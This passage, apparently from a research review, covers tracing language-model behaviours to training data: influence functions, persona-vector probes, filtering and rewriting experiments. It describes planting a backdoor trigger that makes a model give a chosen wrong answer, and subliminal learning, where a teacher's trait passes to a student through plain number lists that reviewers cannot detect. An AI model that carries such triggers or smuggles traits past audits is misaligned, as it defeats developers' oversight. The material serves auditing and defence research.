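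The most influential examples also differ between models. Influence scores from the same model trained with different random seeds had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some pairs had negative correlations for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually changed OLMo's behaviour less than filtering with its own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Developers who train different models on the same dataset therefore can't rely on a single list of its worst examples.

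### Measuring a trait inside the model

Incidental details in the reference text can also distort influence scores. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market. The answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. An ordinary influence function traced the answer mainly to training examples about generic subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

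Their alternative measures the trait through the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers can represent a trait such as "evil" as a direction, v, among these numbers. One way to find the direction is to train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the activations of responses with the trait from those of responses without it. For a text with activations a, the product v·a measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this product into the influence formula, in place of the gradient of the reference loss:

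estimated change in v·a if example z is deleted = ∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n.

Two other scores use the same direction but take less compute because they need no gradients. The vector filter is v·a for the training response. The projection difference is that value minus v·a for the response the model would have written itself. Suppose two training responses both score 4 for evil, and the model's own responses to the same prompts score 1 and 3.5. The vector filter is 4 for both examples, but their projection differences are 3 and 0.5, because the second response is close to what the model already does.

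The projection difference comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025), which are directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. It requires only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can flag training data before training on it. Kowal and colleagues show that both scores that take little compute can be derived from Concept Influence, but the derivation replaces the Hessian and another large matrix with the identity matrix. The derivation explains why the scores are related but doesn't guarantee that they will be close.

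The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half normal and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest or lowest ones and retrained the models.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Results with Qwen |
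|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Behind Concept Influence on all four datasets |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Best for evil on all four datasets |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Best for sycophancy on opinions and medical advice, less reliable for evil on mathematics |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | Good for evil on opinions and medical advice, can fail completely on mathematics |

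The first two times leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in computing time is larger. The scores that were faster to compute did best when the bad examples resembled the unwanted behaviour. Gradients helped with examples that have little to do with evil on the surface, such as a wrong answer about how many hair clips someone sold.

In a test on real data, the vector filter did best, though it needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same 67 for instructions and an evil score of 0.8. This suggests that most of the other conversations were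 redundant for this test, so strict filtering had little effect on the instruction score.

All three scores that use a direction require the auditor to name the trait first. A direction for evil may miss examples that make a model evasive or careless. Similarly, the audit of Anthropic's preference data used a reference set of short responses, which could reveal only one kind of bias.

### When deleting examples changes little

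Influence functions have performed much worse in other tests on large models. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
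|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Here EK-FAC was barely better than chance, while a judge that read the examples solved the problem. The activation method found fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter more than others, although with only one figure per method, the result could be due to chance. They also got better results from EK-FAC on a similar mixture. Their scores contrast good and bad answers to the same question, which may explain some of the difference, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

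Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing dangerous requests. They scored 25,000 training examples for each behaviour, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples pair the word "valid" with words like "feelings", yet the model still validated feelings when retrained without the top 10%.

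The researchers suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, which only taught it to act as an assistant more consistently. The behaviours also appeared after training on only coding problems, although some were weaker. If so, deleting fine-tuning examples can hardly remove them. Refusal was again the exception, since it did not increase after training on coding problems but did appear when the researchers added the examples that their judge and probe had linked to it. The experiment used a shortened version of fine-tuning with 1% of the original data, so the results may differ at full scale.

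### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

An auditor can also rewrite an influential example instead of removing it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that, in large language models, using influence functions to select examples for removal or extra weight often works little better than selecting them at random. These findings are consistent with the poor agreement between influence estimates and refitting in smaller neural networks.

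They studied how often four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should encourage this behaviour most, and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses while keeping the prompts. One prompt in the discouraging group asks whether two pieces of music are similar, "or not something you know". The original response compares them anyway. Deleting this example only removes an overconfident answer, while rewriting the response also adds an example of admitting ignorance.

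Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the amount of weight produced no consistent trend. Rewriting them changed the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, usually by more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. In the next table, "influence" refers to the examples predicted to encourage refusal most. Higher scores are better on all three tests. The first two measure safety on harmful prompts, and the third, XSTest, checks whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

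| Change to the examples | Selection | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Influence | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Influence | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Weight doubled | Influence | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
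| Deleted | Influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |

Deleting these examples slightly lowered the two safety scores, as expected, but so did doubling their weight, which should have made the model safer. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but these weren't always due to how the examples were chosen. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples so that their responses complied reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the influential ones. Choosing examples by influence mattered more when the aim was to strengthen refusal.

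Along with that gain, the XSTest score fell by half, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. But the score fell just as far when the new responses encouraged compliance, so excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation.

Rewriting responses is a good way to change a model, but it is poor evidence about what caused the original behaviour. The new response teaches the model something new, so it can change the behaviour even if the old response had little effect. To test whether the old response was responsible, an auditor still has to remove it and retrain. Like flipping a preference label, rewriting also requires knowing what the right response would have been. This is easier for refusals and admissions of ignorance, where a few standard sentences will do, than for a subtle error in medical advice.

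### Different interventions give different rankings

Deleting an example and doubling its weight may seem like opposite versions of the same test, but they can rank examples differently even when the arithmetic is exact. For a line through the origin, deleting an example changes the slope by its first-order influence divided by one minus its leverage. When its weight is doubled, the divisor is one plus its leverage. Take two examples from the same dataset:

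| Example | First-order influence | Leverage | Change if deleted | Change if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

A matters more if the auditor plans to delete one of them, and B matters more if the plan is to repeat one. (The changes are in opposite directions, so the table gives only their sizes.)

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many disagreements between influence methods arise because the methods estimate different effects, so two methods can disagree and both be correct. An influence score depends on which behaviour is measured, how the data are assumed to change and how the model is assumed to be trained afterwards. In a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could calculate effects accurately, changing any of the three could change the ranking of training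 examples. The effects of a single training step were almost uncorrelated with the effects of re-optimising the model, which influence functions estimate.

In their tests on language models, the choice of how to measure behaviour mattered most. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to different questions. Scores based on the answer alone found the wrong answers well, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. Explanation-based scores worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. Averaging the loss over the whole response, a common default, can hide a one-letter wrong answer among many correct words.

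Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a set of examples that teach the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears in a certain context. The attack worked 80.9% of the time. TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several checkpoints, found the planted examples with an area of 0.87 when it measured the chosen answer. The area fell to 0.48 when it measured the loss on the whole response, and to 0.10, no better than chance, when it measured the explanation. Removing the top 10% of examples in the chosen-answer ranking reduced the attack's success rate to about 5%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Deletion can therefore work very well in a large model when a small group of examples is the only source of the behaviour, which was not the case for the habits that Rosser and Lee tried to remove.

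### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A judge model can find risky financial advice by reading it, but some data give a reader nothing to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a language model can pass on a trait through data that look unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

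1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. None of the lists is a mistake, since any number is an acceptable continuation, and no single list contains anything about cats.

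The effect seems to depend on a few positions in the data. Telling a model that it loves cats slightly changes which digits it prefers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different digits. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removes most of the effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference may be the easiest way for the student to reproduce the teacher's digits.

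Researchers disagree about the other conditions. Cloud and colleagues found transfer when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when the models had independent starting parameters. In their theory, a shared start matters because learning from the teacher's outputs then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes that a shared start is necessary, and reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. Its experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

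Nief and colleagues found narrower conditions for this effect in open chat models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have. They varied this limit, called the rank, and the system prompt, a standing instruction about what the model is. The table shows how often the student model named wolves after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it did so 8.9% of the time.

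| System prompt in fine-tuning | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | Empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference was strong only at some LoRA ranks and mostly disappeared when the prompt changed. It also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, so they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. That claim is too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer does not require low-rank adapters, and Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. The results do show that an auditor can miss a trait completely by testing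 the student with the wrong system prompt.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the original, and that a related trait can become more prominent than the original. An auditor who checks only for a love of emerald could therefore miss a preference for a similar colour.

Classifiers, judges and rubrics that rate examples by their meaning can't find the signal in these lists. Divergence tokens would show where it is, but finding them requires the teacher, or at least a good guess about which model produced the data and what traits it might have. Checking records of where the data came from may therefore be more useful than reading the lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also mentions a method that recovers the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that explains the teacher's output. This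 method analyses the dataset as a whole instead of judging each list separately.
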